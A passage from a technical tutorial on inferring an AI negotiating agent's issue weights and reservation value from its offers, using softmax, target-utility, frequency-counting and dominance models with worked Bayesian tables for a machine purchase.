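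Theory does not provide a value for β either. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which uses another name for the softmax rule, shows that several independent sets of axioms lead to the formula but that none of them determines β. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices can reveal only the product of β and the utilities. In the negotiation over the machine, utility runs from 0 to 1, which fixes the scale and gives β a definite meaning. A buyer without a good estimate of β can put several values on the list, such as 5, 10 and 20, and combine each with every set of weights.

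### The probability splits issue by issue

When utility is additive and the agent can combine the options freely, the softmax rule becomes much easier to compute. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

exp(β(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃)) = exp(βw₁v₁) × exp(βw₂v₂) × exp(βw₃v₃)

The sum in the denominator factors in the same way, because it includes every combination of options exactly once. The probability of a package is therefore the probability of its price, times that of its delivery time, times that of its warranty. On each issue, the probability of an option is exp(βwᵢvᵢ) divided by the sum of that expression over the issue's own options. For the price-minded agent at β = 5, this gives:

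| Issue | Agent's best option | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (weight 0.6) | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Delivery (weight 0.3) | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Warranty (weight 0.1) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The third offer has the best price and the middle option on the other two issues, so its probability is 0.79 × 0.28 × 0.33, or about 0.07. For the warranty-minded agent it is 0.02. Handling each issue separately saves little work with 27 packages, but with ten issues of five options each, the buyer has to add up 50 terms instead of nearly ten million.

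The split fails if some packages are impossible. If the supplier can't both deliver within 30 days and give a three-year warranty, the sum no longer factors because it must leave those packages out. The split also fails if the agent never makes an offer below its reservation value, because whether a low price is possible then depends on the delivery time and the warranty.

### Where softmax fits badly

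The rule does not account for time. In every round, the most probable offer is the agent's favorite package, so the formula treats each concession as a mistake. An agent that comes down steadily from 1.00 to 0.60 would look increasingly careless.

The softmax rule works better when applied to a narrower choice. The buyer could assume that by the second round the agent had decided to concede one step on one issue, which left it three packages to choose from, and model only which issue it picked. At β = 10, the price-minded agent would concede on warranty with a probability of 0.69, and the warranty-minded agent with a probability of 0.06. The rule also suits a negotiation in which the buyer presents three complete packages and asks the agent which it likes best, because the buyer then knows the alternatives and doesn't have to guess a target.

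Under Luce's condition, listing nearly identical alternatives separately inflates their combined probability. Suppose the buyer's list of delivery times includes 89 and 91 days as well as 90, and the agent values all three about equally. At β = 5, the price-minded agent's probability of asking for roughly 90 days rises from 0.59 to 0.81, although the agent has not changed. The buyer should therefore merge options that the agent would consider practically identical.

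*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* also describes a version of the rule for agents with habits. It multiplies exp(βU) by a baseline, the probability that the agent would choose a package if utility played no part. This could help with language models that favor round numbers or the middle option on every issue, but the buyer would need to have seen the same model in other negotiations to estimate the baseline.

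*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that softmax is not the only plausible model of imperfect choice. In a *random-utility* model, which marketing researchers often use, the agent's valuation of each package varies a little at random, and the agent always picks the package it values most at that moment. If the variation follows one specific distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Other distributions give different probabilities, but three or four offers would rarely be enough to show which distribution was right.

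### Counting options

The simplest method uses no candidate utility functions at all. The buyer counts how often each option appears in the agent's offers and takes the common ones to be the valuable ones. For the weights, the buyer looks at how often each issue changes, on the assumption that an agent holds firm where it cares most. One version of the formulas is

estimated option value = times the agent offered the option / times it offered the most common option on that issue

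estimated weight = times the issue stayed the same from one offer to the next / the same count summed over all issues

Baarslag and colleagues report that this *frequency analysis* and Bayesian learning were among the most popular ways of estimating preferences in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017), in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, say that frequency counting outperforms more complex methods such as Bayesian models. This is plausible because a Bayesian model with a bad guess about the concession rate will misread the offers, and frequency counting avoids that error by making no such guess.

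Counting also has some theoretical support. If an agent follows the softmax rule and the probability splits issue by issue, the counts contain all the information that the offers carry about its preferences. Over 1,000 offers, the price-minded agent at β = 5 would be expected to choose the options about this often:

| Issue | Best option | Middle option | Worst option | Logarithm of best ÷ worst |
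|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 786 | 175 | 39 | 3.0 |
| Delivery | 590 | 279 | 132 | 1.5 |
| Warranty | 419 | 327 | 254 | 0.5 |

The last column is β times the weight. Its entries add up to 5, which is β, and dividing each entry by 5 gives the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The buyer has recovered both β and the weights from the counts alone.

This works because 1,000 offers make the frequencies reliable. If each offer independently has a 50% chance of including an option, the option's observed share is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 offers and by about 16 points after ten. Baarslag and colleagues note that two programs may exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute, while people may exchange as few as ten in a whole negotiation.

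The machine supplier's three offers show how badly the method can do with little data. The agent asked for a one-year warranty once and a two-year warranty twice, so the formula gives them values of 0.5 and 1, which is the wrong order. The agent conceded on warranty early and then left it alone, so the level it offered most often was the one it had conceded to, not the one it preferred. The estimated weights are 0.5 for price and 0.25 each for delivery and warranty. The price weight is sensible, but the equal weights don't show whether delivery or warranty matters more to the agent.

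More offers don't always improve the estimate. If the agent repeats its opening package 500 times, no issue changes, and the estimated weights are equal regardless of the true weights. Long runs of late concessions can cause a different problem by filling the record with options the agent accepts only reluctantly.

Frequency counting is still in use. ChargingBoul, which competed in 2022 and which Shymanski described in a paper published in December 2025, updates a frequency-based model with every offer it receives. It came second in the 2022 contest for individual utility, averaging 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. This shows that a very good negotiator can use frequency counting, but it is weak evidence that the estimated preferences were accurate. ChargingBoul uses them mainly near the deadline, to decide whether to give in to a stubborn opponent, and much of its success probably came from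 its own slow concessions.

Its method for classifying opponents also needs long records. The program splits the opponent's list of offers in half, checks whether the later half contains more distinct packages, and if so repeats the check on that half. It labels the opponent a late conceder if the later half contains more distinct packages at least five times. A list of ten offers is too short to split five times.

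### Ruling out dominated moves

A more cautious buyer may not want to assume anything about targets, β or frequencies. It may be enough to suppose that the agent avoids *strictly dominated* moves, meaning those that leave it worse off than some alternative whatever the other side does. This gives a very crude likelihood, which is 0 if the agent made a strictly dominated move under the hypothesis. Otherwise, the agent's behavior counts neither for nor against the hypothesis.

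Cui and Yu (2023), in *Inferring Private Valuations from Behavioral Data in Bilateral Sequential Bargaining*, apply this idea to the lowest price that a seller would take. Their framework, BLUE, begins with three assumptions:

- A seller who accepts a price values the item at no more than that price.
- A seller who refuses a price in the last round values the item at no less than that price.
- A seller never proposes a price below its own valuation.

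Suppose the supplier's agent negotiates with one buyer over price alone. It asks $10,000, comes down to $9,600 and refuses a final bid of $8,500. The lowest price it would accept is then between $8,500 and $9,600. If it later accepts $9,200 from a second buyer for an identical machine, the range narrows to $8,500–$9,200. A third negotiation could narrow it again, provided the supplier's valuation hasn't changed.

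To estimate where the valuation lies within the interval, Cui and Yu train a neural network to predict a seller's decision from its valuation and the earlier offers. They don't know the true valuations, so they train the network both to predict the decisions that sellers made and to imply valuations that fall within the intervals. They then use Bayes' rule to turn the network's predictions into a probability for each possible valuation. An extended version first sorts the sellers into groups that bargain in similar ways.

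With simulated sellers, whose valuations ranged from 10 to 98, the extended version had a typical error of less than 4, compared with about 6.5 for taking the midpoint of each interval. Cui and Yu then tested it on eBay data covering 32,099 sellers and 358,641 negotiations. Its estimates fell within the intervals 89.0% of the time, but this is not very impressive, since it was trained directly to put them there.

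A better test uses the private limits that sellers can give eBay for accepting or declining offers automatically. The estimates fell between these limits 77.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the midpoints. The three assumptions alone therefore account for much of the accuracy, and a model of behavior improves it noticeably. But learning that model took hundreds of thousands of negotiations, and a buyer who meets one supplier's agent has no comparable data.

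BLUE covers only price. For several issues, the same reasoning can produce limits on the weights if the buyer also assumes that the agent doesn't refuse a package and then propose one it values less. Baarslag and colleagues describe a common rule that has this effect, in which a program accepts any offer worth more to it than the one it was about to send. ChargingBoul follows such a rule. If its next offer would be worse for it than a package it has already turned down, it instead proposes the best package it has turned down.

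Suppose that just before the third round the buyer had proposed $9,000, 90 days and one year, with option values of (0.5, 1, 1). The agent refused and offered $10,000, 60 days and two years, with values of (1, 0.5, 0.5). If it liked its own offer at least as much, then

w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ ≥ 0.5w₁ + w₂ + w₃

which simplifies to w₁ ≥ w₂ + w₃. Since the weights sum to 1, price must have a weight of at least 0.5. That leaves only two of the six rankings, or 10 of the 36 sets of weights in steps of 0.1. The buyer learned this without guessing a target or a value of β, but had to choose a proposal that put price against both of the other issues. By contrast, the agent's three offers on their own rule out no set of weights, because each is simply worse for the agent than the one before.

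### Acceptances, refusals and the reservation value

The agent's answers to the buyer's proposals matter most for estimating its reservation value. An acceptance sets an upper bound on that value, just as the agent's own offers do. A refusal is harder to interpret. In the last round, it means that the agent prefers no deal to the proposed one, but earlier it may only mean that the agent expects a better deal by waiting.

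Suppose that the talks end when the agent refuses a final proposal of $9,000, 60 days and one year. If the agent is price-minded, this package is worth 0.55 to it. The worst package it ever offered was worth 0.80, so its reservation value lies between 0.55 and 0.80. If the agent is warranty-minded, the refused package is worth 0.80, but it had earlier offered one worth only 0.55. No reservation value is compatible with both decisions, which rules out the warranty-minded hypothesis. A refusal can therefore be evidence about the weights as well as the reservation value.

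Taking "rules out" literally would be risky. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes an agent for natural-language bargaining games in which two sides divide a pot of money. The agent assumes that each opponent accepts an offer exactly when its share is above some threshold, which stays fixed throughout the game. Among 19,454 opponents who had both accepted and rejected offers, 93.1% behaved consistently with a single threshold. The assumption is good, but the rest broke it at least once. If the buyer gave decisions that contradict a hypothesis a likelihood of zero, one such slip would permanently eliminate the true hypothesis. The buyer can avoid this by giving those decisions a small probability, such as 0.05.

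A smoother alternative is to apply the softmax rule to the choice between accepting and refusing:

P(accept x | H) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(x) − threshold)))

An offer at the threshold then has a probability of 0.5. At β = 20, an offer 0.1 above the threshold has a probability of 0.88, and one 0.1 below it has a probability of 0.12. Such a curve can still miss some habits. In the pot-splitting games, many thresholds were exactly at the even split, and the fitted model was least reliable for offers just below half.

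The thresholds in those games also rose with the opponent's patience, although less steeply than bargaining theory predicts. A patient opponent holds out for more because it loses less by waiting. A threshold estimated from refusals before the last round may therefore be well above the reservation value, and a buyer who confuses the two will concede too much.

The buyer can also estimate the reservation value from the agent's concessions, but only if the buyer knows the deadline. According to Baarslag and colleagues, current methods assume that an agent stops conceding near its reservation value as time runs out. Suppose the agent's target starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 per round until it reaches the reservation value at the deadline. The reservation value is 0.75 if there are five rounds of concessions, 0.50 if there are ten, and zero if there are 20. The buyer can work out the rate of concession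 from the offers, but that rate is the same in all three cases. Several of the methods that Baarslag and colleagues review estimate the deadline and the reservation value together, but they have to assume that concessions follow a particular pattern.

All of those methods also deal with a single issue, usually price. Extending them to several issues was still an open problem when the survey appeared, and Konishi and colleagues likewise left reservation values to future work. In a small negotiation, the buyer can add reservation values to the list of hypotheses. Combining six rankings with reservation values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives 24 rows. The buyer can then use both offers and refusals to judge which rows remain plausible, although the reservation values will usually stay more uncertain than the weights.

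### Which model to use

The number of offers narrows the choice of model most. Frequency counting is too noisy to be worthwhile with fewer than about 20 offers, but with several hundred it is quick and often good enough, especially if the agent varies its packages and doesn't concede much. Most people who negotiate with an AI agent will have far fewer than that, and their choice depends on what they know about the deadline and how consistent they expect the agent to be.

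| What the buyer knows | Suitable likelihood | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Few offers, steady concessions, known deadline | Target utility | σ of about 0.1 |
| Few offers, steady concessions, unknown deadline | Target utility with several concession rates on the list | σ of 0.1 to 0.2 |
| The agent picks from packages that the buyer presents | Softmax choice | Several values of β |
| Several hundred varied offers | Frequency counting | None |
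| Little idea of how the agent bargains | Avoidance of dominated moves | Error rate of about 0.05 |

Not knowing the deadline matters less early in the talks. If the supplier's agent lowers its target linearly to 0.5 over ten rounds of concessions, its target for the third offer is 0.90. If it takes 20 rounds, the target is 0.95, and if it concedes late, the target is close to 1. A σ of 0.1 covers these cases reasonably well, but it doesn't cover an agent that concedes quickly, whose target could already be about 0.64. A buyer who suspects a fast conceder should add that concession rate to the list.

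Consistency is easiest to judge from the agent's own record. If the agent refuses a package and later offers one that is worse for it on every issue, it is not choosing reliably, and the buyer should use a larger σ or a smaller β. The buyer can also repeat a choice between packages, listing them in a different order. If the agent's answer changes, that is direct evidence that its choices are noisy.

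The buyer can use different likelihoods for different events in the same negotiation, such as the target formula for the agent's offers and the threshold formula for its refusals. But a refusal and the accompanying counter-offer often come from one decision. If the agent refuses because the proposal is below its target and then offers a package at the target, multiplying the two likelihoods as if they were independent counts some of the evidence twice. In that case it is safer to update on the counter-offer and keep the refusal as a check.

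## A worked example of updating after each offer

The buyer of the machine starts with six hypotheses, one for each order of importance, and gives each a prior probability of 1/6. The agent has made three offers, with option values of (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 0.5) for price, delivery and warranty. The buyer expects a short negotiation and so assumes the agent's target utility falls by 0.1 per round, from 1.0 to 0.9 and then 0.8. This is twice the concession rate that Hindriks and Tykhonov used. The buyer sets σ, the typical gap between an offer and the target, at 0.1. Other choices of rate or σ would give different probabilities.

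Downey (2021) lays out Bayes' rule as a table that works well in a spreadsheet. Each hypothesis has a row, with columns for its prior, its likelihood, the product of the two, and its posterior. The posterior is the row's product divided by the sum of the products in all the rows.

### The first two offers

The opening offer is worth 1.0 to the agent in every row, which equals the target. Every likelihood is therefore 1, and every posterior is still 1/6.

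The second offer keeps the agent's best price and delivery time but moves to the middle warranty option. If the order is price, delivery, warranty, its utility is

1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.917

This is 0.017 above the target of 0.9. The likelihood is exp(−0.017² / (2 × 0.1²)), or 0.986, and multiplying by the prior of 1/6 gives 0.164. The other rows work the same way:

| Order of importance | Prior | Utility of offer 2 | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
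|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, warranty | 0.167 | 0.917 | 0.986 | 0.164 | 0.234 |
| Price, warranty, delivery | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.133 | 0.190 |
| Delivery, price, warranty | 0.167 | 0.917 | 0.986 | 0.164 | 0.234 |
| Delivery, warranty, price | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.133 | 0.190 |
| Warranty, price, delivery | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.325 | 0.054 | 0.077 |
| Warranty, delivery, price | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.325 | 0.054 | 0.077 |
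| Total | 1 | | | 0.704 | 1 |

The agent gave up half the value of its warranty option and nothing else, so the utility of this offer is 1 − 0.5 × (warranty weight). The rows come in pairs because the utility depends only on that weight. The buyer has learned that warranty is probably not the agent's main concern, but has learned nothing about whether price matters more than delivery.

### The third offer

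The posteriors from the second offer become the priors for the third. The agent has now also moved to the middle delivery option, and the target is 0.8.

| Order of importance | Prior | Utility of offer 3 | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, warranty | 0.234 | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.206 | 0.39 |
| Price, warranty, delivery | 0.190 | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.167 | 0.32 |
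| Delivery, price, warranty | 0.234 | 0.667 | 0.411 | 0.096 | 0.18 |
| Delivery, warranty, price | 0.190 | 0.583 | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Warranty, price, delivery | 0.077 | 0.667 | 0.411 | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| Warranty, delivery, price | 0.077 | 0.583 | 0.096 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.526 | 1 |

Price comes first in the top two rows, so it is the heaviest issue with a probability of 0.71.

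The agent has conceded nothing on price in the third offer, and the other two issues are at their middle options, so the offer's utility depends only on the price weight: 0.5 + 0.5 × (price weight). The third offer is also more informative than the second. If the agent ranks price first and warranty last, the second offer is 3.0 times as probable as under the reverse order, and the third is 9.2 times as probable. Together, the two offers are 28 times as probable under the first order.

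However, none of the six rows makes the third offer worth as much as 0.8. A price weight of 0.6 would, but the list has no weight above 1/2. The table can show which of the six orders fits best, but not that a more uneven set of weights would fit better.

### Does the order matter?

The buyer could have processed the third offer first. On its own, it raises the probability that price is heaviest from 0.33 to 0.64, and adding the second offer then brings it to 0.71, as before. The lecture notes *Bayes Rule* state that updating one observation at a time, in any order, gives the same posterior as using all the data at once. The buyer can therefore check the spreadsheet by multiplying the two likelihoods in each row together and by 1/6, then rescaling the products to sum to 1. The result should match the final column.

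Nevertheless, the round in which the agent made each offer matters under the target model. If the agent had swapped its second and third offers, the buyer would have compared (1, 0.5, 0.5) with a target of 0.9 and (1, 1, 0.5) with a target of 0.8. The most probable preference order would then have been price, warranty, delivery, with probability 0.53. So the buyer can enter the offers in any order but has to compare each one with the target for its round.

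### Building the spreadsheet

With the weights in columns B to D, the priors in column E and the first hypothesis in row 2, the second offer needs four formulas:

| Column | Content | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| F | Utility | =B2+C2+0.5*D2 |
| G | Likelihood | =EXP(-((F2-0.9)^2)/0.02) |
| H | Product | =E2*G2 |
| I | Posterior | =H2/SUM(H$2:H$7) |

The buyer copies these down to row 7. Without the extra brackets around the square, Excel would apply the minus sign before squaring, and the worst-fitting hypotheses would get the highest likelihoods. For the third offer, the buyer adds four more columns with column I as the prior, a factor of 0.5 on delivery as well as warranty, and a target of 0.8.

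Writing out every product also makes mistakes easier to find. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) built a display that helps people negotiate a rental agreement with GPT-4, and published a full example of its calculations. For each issue, the display estimates which of seven options the AI is likely to accept. The stated rule gives a likelihood of 0.8 to the option the AI has just proposed, 0.4 to its neighbors and 0.1 to the rest. In the example, the AI has just proposed option 5, but option 4 also gets 0.8, apparently because the AI proposed it earlier. Option 5 ends up with a probability of 0.52, but the stated rule would give it about 0.68.

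A buyer could give the job to a language model instead, but should ask for the whole table. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on recommending flights based on a user's earlier choices. Without special training, its main model, Gemma-2 9B, agreed with the ideal Bayesian recommendation about as often as random guessing would. After training on the ideal recommendations, it agreed 84% of the time. Current frontier models are far more capable and can run the calculation as code, but the table lets the buyer check the result.

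### The same offers under the softmax rule

The softmax rule gives an offer a probability proportional to exp(βU), whatever the round. Multiplying the probabilities of three offers adds their utilities in the exponent, so the buyer can update on all three at once. Price has option values of 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3. Delivery has 1, 1 and 0.5, and warranty has 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so their totals are 2.5 and 2. With equal priors, the posterior is therefore proportional to

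exp(β(3w_price + 2.5w_delivery + 2w_warranty))

With β = 6, the first row has a total utility of 3/2 + 2.5/3 + 2/6 = 2.667 and an exponent of 16. Since exp(16) is nearly nine million, subtracting 16 from every exponent first is convenient. This divides every row by the same number, so the posteriors don't change.

| Order of importance | Total utility | Exponent (× 6) | exp(exponent − 16) | Posterior |
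|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, warranty | 2.667 | 16.0 | 1.000 | 0.358 |
| Price, warranty, delivery | 2.583 | 15.5 | 0.607 | 0.217 |
| Delivery, price, warranty | 2.583 | 15.5 | 0.607 | 0.217 |
| Delivery, warranty, price | 2.417 | 14.5 | 0.223 | 0.080 |
| Warranty, price, delivery | 2.417 | 14.5 | 0.223 | 0.080 |
| Warranty, delivery, price | 2.333 | 14.0 | 0.135 | 0.048 |
| Total | | | 2.795 | 1 |

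Price is now the heaviest issue with a probability of 0.57 (0.5749 before rounding). The two models compare as follows:

| Probability of being the heaviest issue | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After offer 1, either model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After offer 2, target utility | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| After offer 2, softmax | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| After offer 3, target utility | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
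| After offer 3, softmax | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

### Why the normalizing term cancels

The full softmax formula divides exp(βU) by a sum over all the packages the agent could have offered, and the table above leaves that sum out. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which applies the same formula to robots that learn from human choices, shows that the posterior contains two sums, one over the options the chooser could have picked and one over the hypotheses. The buyer always needs the sum over hypotheses, which is the total at the bottom of the table, but can leave out the sum over options only if it is the same under every hypothesis.

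In this example, the softmax denominator is the same for every hypothesis. Because the softmax probability splits issue by issue, the denominator's sum over 27 packages is a product of three smaller sums, one per issue. At β = 6, an issue with a weight of 1/2 contributes 1 + exp(1.5) + exp(3) = 25.57, a weight of 1/3 contributes 11.11, and a weight of 1/6 contributes 5.37. Each hypothesis has one issue of each weight, so the product is always about 1,524. Dividing every row by this number three times, once per offer, does not change the posteriors.

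As with the target formula, the buyer would need the division again after adding a row with different weights. For weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is about 2,324. Without the division, that row would appear three times as probable as the row for the order price, delivery, warranty, when it is actually 0.85 times as probable.

Any other factor that is the same in every row also cancels. For example, the buyer can ignore the constant in front of Hindriks and Tykhonov's bell curve, which is 3.99 when σ is 0.1. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's display includes a factor meant to reduce the influence of the AI's proposals when the AI behaves inconsistently, but this factor multiplies all seven options equally, so it doesn't change their probabilities. To give an offer less influence, the buyer has to bring the likelihoods closer together, for example by raising σ or lowering β.

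### Why softmax learns less here

Under softmax, the factor by which an offer changes the odds between two hypotheses depends only on the difference in the utility they give the offer. For both the second and third offers, the highest and lowest utilities in the six rows differ by 1/6. At β = 6, each offer can therefore raise the odds of the most favored row over the least favored by a factor of exp(1), or 2.7. Over the two offers, the factor can reach 7.4, compared with 28 under the target model.

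Most of the difference comes from the third offer. Its utility is 0.217 below the target if price ranks last and 0.05 below if price ranks first. The first distance is about four times the second, but the bell curve uses the square of the distance, which is about 19 times as large. Softmax has no target, and the logarithm of its likelihood changes in proportion to the utility itself.

Adding up the utilities also loses some information. The orders "price, warranty, delivery" and "delivery, price, warranty" have the same total utility, so softmax can't separate them. The second offer's utility is 0.083 lower under the first order than under the other, and the third offer's is 0.083 higher. The target model assigns the two orders 0.32 and 0.18 because it accounts for how far each offer's utility should have fallen by its round.

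A larger β would make the buyer more confident. At about 11, softmax would match the target model's 0.71, and at 50 the probability would be 0.98. But if β were 50, an agent with the most probable order would make the third offer only about once in 270,000 choices. The posterior would be nearly certain even though the agent's behavior would be almost impossible under the model. A moderate value such as 6 is more believable for an agent that has already moved away from its favorite package twice.

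For this agent, 0.71 is the better estimate if the buyer has good reason to expect a steady concession of about 0.1 per round. Otherwise, 0.57 is safer because it doesn't depend on the buyer's guess about the concession rate.

Some programs slow their learning on purpose. The bargaining program in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* does so because a single demand once moved its average estimate of an opponent's patience from 0.819 to 0.92 and led it to make a large concession. It uses the same bell curve, with σ = 0.08, and then mixes the new probabilities with the old ones:

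new probability = (1 − m) × posterior + m × previous probability, with m = 3 / (3 + n)

where n is the number of updates so far, including the current one. The first update therefore has only a quarter of its normal effect, and the second has 40%. If the machine's buyer did the same with the two informative offers under the target model, the probability that price is heaviest would reach only 0.48. This seems too cautious for three offers that follow a regular pattern. It also makes the result depend on the order of the updates. A larger σ is a cleaner way to express doubt about the agent's tactics.

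### What a counter-offer is worth to the agent

The buyer can now estimate how much the agent would like a package that nobody has proposed yet. Suppose the buyer is considering $9,000, 90 days and one year, with option values of (0.5, 1, 1). Its expected utility is the average of its utilities under the six hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The package is worth 0.75 to the agent if price ranks first, 0.833 if it ranks second and 0.917 if it ranks last. Under the target model, the probabilities of these three cases are 0.709, 0.242 and 0.048, so

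0.709 × 0.75 + 0.242 × 0.833 + 0.048 × 0.917 = 0.78

Because the option values are known and utility is a weighted sum, the buyer can save work by averaging the weights first and then using the averages to value any package. Tsvilodub and colleagues note a similar simplification for the flights. The average weights are 0.44 for price, 0.31 for delivery and 0.25 for warranty under the target model, and 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26 under softmax. The price concession lowers the agent's utility by half of 0.44, which again leaves 0.78.

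| Package | Before any offers | Target utility | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000, 90 days, 1 year | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| $8,000, 90 days, 1 year | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| $10,000, 30 days, 1 year | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| $10,000, 90 days, 3 years | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The two models differ noticeably on whether price comes first, but they rank these four packages in the same order. If the buyer wants the agent's worst option on one issue, warranty looks like the best choice under both models.

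Averaging over the hypotheses can lead the buyer to a different proposal than using only the most probable one. Suppose the buyer would be equally happy with $1,000 off the opening offer or a three-year warranty. If the true order is price, delivery, warranty, the warranty leaves the agent with 0.83 and the discount leaves it with 0.75, so a buyer who looked only at that row would ask for the warranty. But that row has a probability of only 0.39, and in the next most probable row the warranty leaves the agent with 0.67. On average, the discount is slightly better for the agent, at 0.78 compared with 0.75.

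Graded weights may also be closer to how people judge one another. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked people to predict how another player would choose between two ways of dividing money. They modeled the predictions with the same cycle of softmax likelihoods and updated priors, but let the other player's preferences vary continuously. This model fitted the predictions better than non-Bayesian models did, and better than over 15,000 models that sorted players into types. The six orders are also types, but averaging the weights makes the final estimate less coarse.

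An average is less useful for predicting whether the agent will accept. The proposal has an expected utility of 0.78 for the agent, compared with 0.72 for its latest offer, but the proposal is better only in the rows where price does not rank first. Those rows have a combined probability of 0.29. In the rows where price ranks first, both packages are worth exactly 0.75. An agent that accepts only proposals better than its last offer would therefore accept with a probability of 0.29. If it instead compares the proposal with its next offer, and its next target is 0.7, it would accept in all six rows.

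Such estimates seem to improve the outcome more when there are more issues to trade. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai had 32 people negotiate with GPT-4 over one, three, five and seven issues, with and without a display of the estimates. People's payoffs held steady up to three issues and then fell sharply without the display, but did not decline significantly with it. The display also brought agreements closer to the nearest one at which neither side could gain without the other losing. It reduced this distance by 12.4 points with seven issues, 5.5 with three and only 0.09 with one. Everyone negotiated without the display first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although it would not obviously explain why the benefit grew with the number of issues.

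The program for the GLEE games fits this pattern. In its bargaining games, which divide a single sum of money, replacing the estimates of the opponent with fixed values lowered the average score only from 0.238 to 0.234. When money is the only issue, the buyer can't look for a less important one to trade.

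## Reporting the uncertainty and checking that it is right

After three offers, the buyer of the machine estimates the agent's price weight at 0.44. That figure alone can mislead, because none of the six candidate orders has that price weight and readers can't tell whether the estimate is based on three offers or fifty. The buyer therefore needs to report how uncertain the estimate is and check that the stated uncertainty is realistic.

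### What to report about the weights

With the short list, the buyer can report the full distribution of each weight, because each can take only three values. The probability of a value is the sum of the posteriors of the rows that contain it. The target-utility model with σ = 0.1 gives:

| Issue | Weight 1/6 | Weight 1/3 | Weight 1/2 | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
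| Price | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.094 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Delivery | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.126 | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| Warranty | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

The standard deviation measures how far the possible weights typically lie from their mean. For price it is

√(0.709 × (0.500 − 0.443)² + 0.242 × (0.333 − 0.443)² + 0.048 × (0.167 − 0.443)²) = 0.094

Before any offers, it was 0.136 for every issue. The offers have reduced the uncertainty about the price weight by about a third, but the buyer has learned little about the delivery weight.

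A *credible interval* is a range that contains the weight with at least a stated posterior probability. The 90% interval for delivery covers every value on the list, so the buyer can't yet exclude any of them. With so few possible values, an interval rarely has a probability of exactly 90%. The price interval has a probability of 95% and the warranty interval 93%, and the buyer should report those figures.

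When planning a trade, the buyer often needs to know only which of two issues matters more to the agent. Adding up the probabilities of the rows in which price outweighs warranty gives 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.77 for price outweighing delivery and 0.61 for delivery outweighing warranty. The buyer could reasonably plan around the 0.89, but the 0.61 is not much better than chance.

*Entropy* summarises the uncertainty about the whole order in one number:

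entropy = −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H)

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability and highest when all are equally probable. For the six orders, it starts at 2.58 bits, falls to 2.46 after the second offer and reaches 2.00 after the third. Four equally likely orders would also have an entropy of two bits, so the offers have in effect reduced six possibilities to four.

Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest using the spread of the posterior to judge whether learning is working. If the probabilities stay nearly equal after many offers, a negotiating program could stop relying on its estimate, concede very slowly and wait for an acceptable offer. But a narrow posterior, which has low entropy, shows only that the buyer is confident, and a wrong assumption about the agent's tactics can also produce one.

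### What to report about a package

The same weights give some packages a much more certain value than others. The buyer was considering two requests, $1,000 off the opening offer or a three-year warranty. Their expected utilities for the agent are close, but their spreads differ:

| Package | Mean utility | Standard deviation | Probability of at least 0.7 | Probability of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
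| $9,000, 90 days, 1 year | 0.78 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| $10,000, 90 days, 3 years | 0.75 | 0.105 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

If the agent accepts anything worth at least 0.7 to it, the discount is more likely to be accepted. If the agent requires at least 0.8, the warranty is about twice as likely to be accepted, even though its mean is lower. So the buyer should report the probability of reaching a plausible threshold as well as the mean.

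The probability of 1.00 depends on which weights are on the list. An agent with a price weight of 0.8 would value the discounted package at only 0.60, but no row on the list has a price weight above 1/2.

The buyer should calculate these spreads from the utilities in the six rows, not from the standard deviations of the separate weights. When one weight is higher, the others must add up to less, so some of the uncertainty cancels out. For example, a package with the middle option on every issue is worth exactly 0.5 in all six rows, so its standard deviation is 0. Treating the weights as independent would give 0.09.

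### How the assumed noise changes the answer

All these figures assume that the agent's offers typically stray from the target by σ = 0.1. If the buyer assumes σ = 0.05 instead, the probability that price has the largest weight, given the same three offers, rises from 0.71 to 0.97. The standard deviation of the price weight falls from 0.094 to 0.029.

Halving σ multiplies the exponent in the likelihood by four, which has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the fourth power. The buyer becomes as confident as if the agent had made each offer four times.

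The assumed concession rate matters as well. A sensitivity table repeats the calculation for several plausible settings. Here it shows the probability that price is the heaviest issue:

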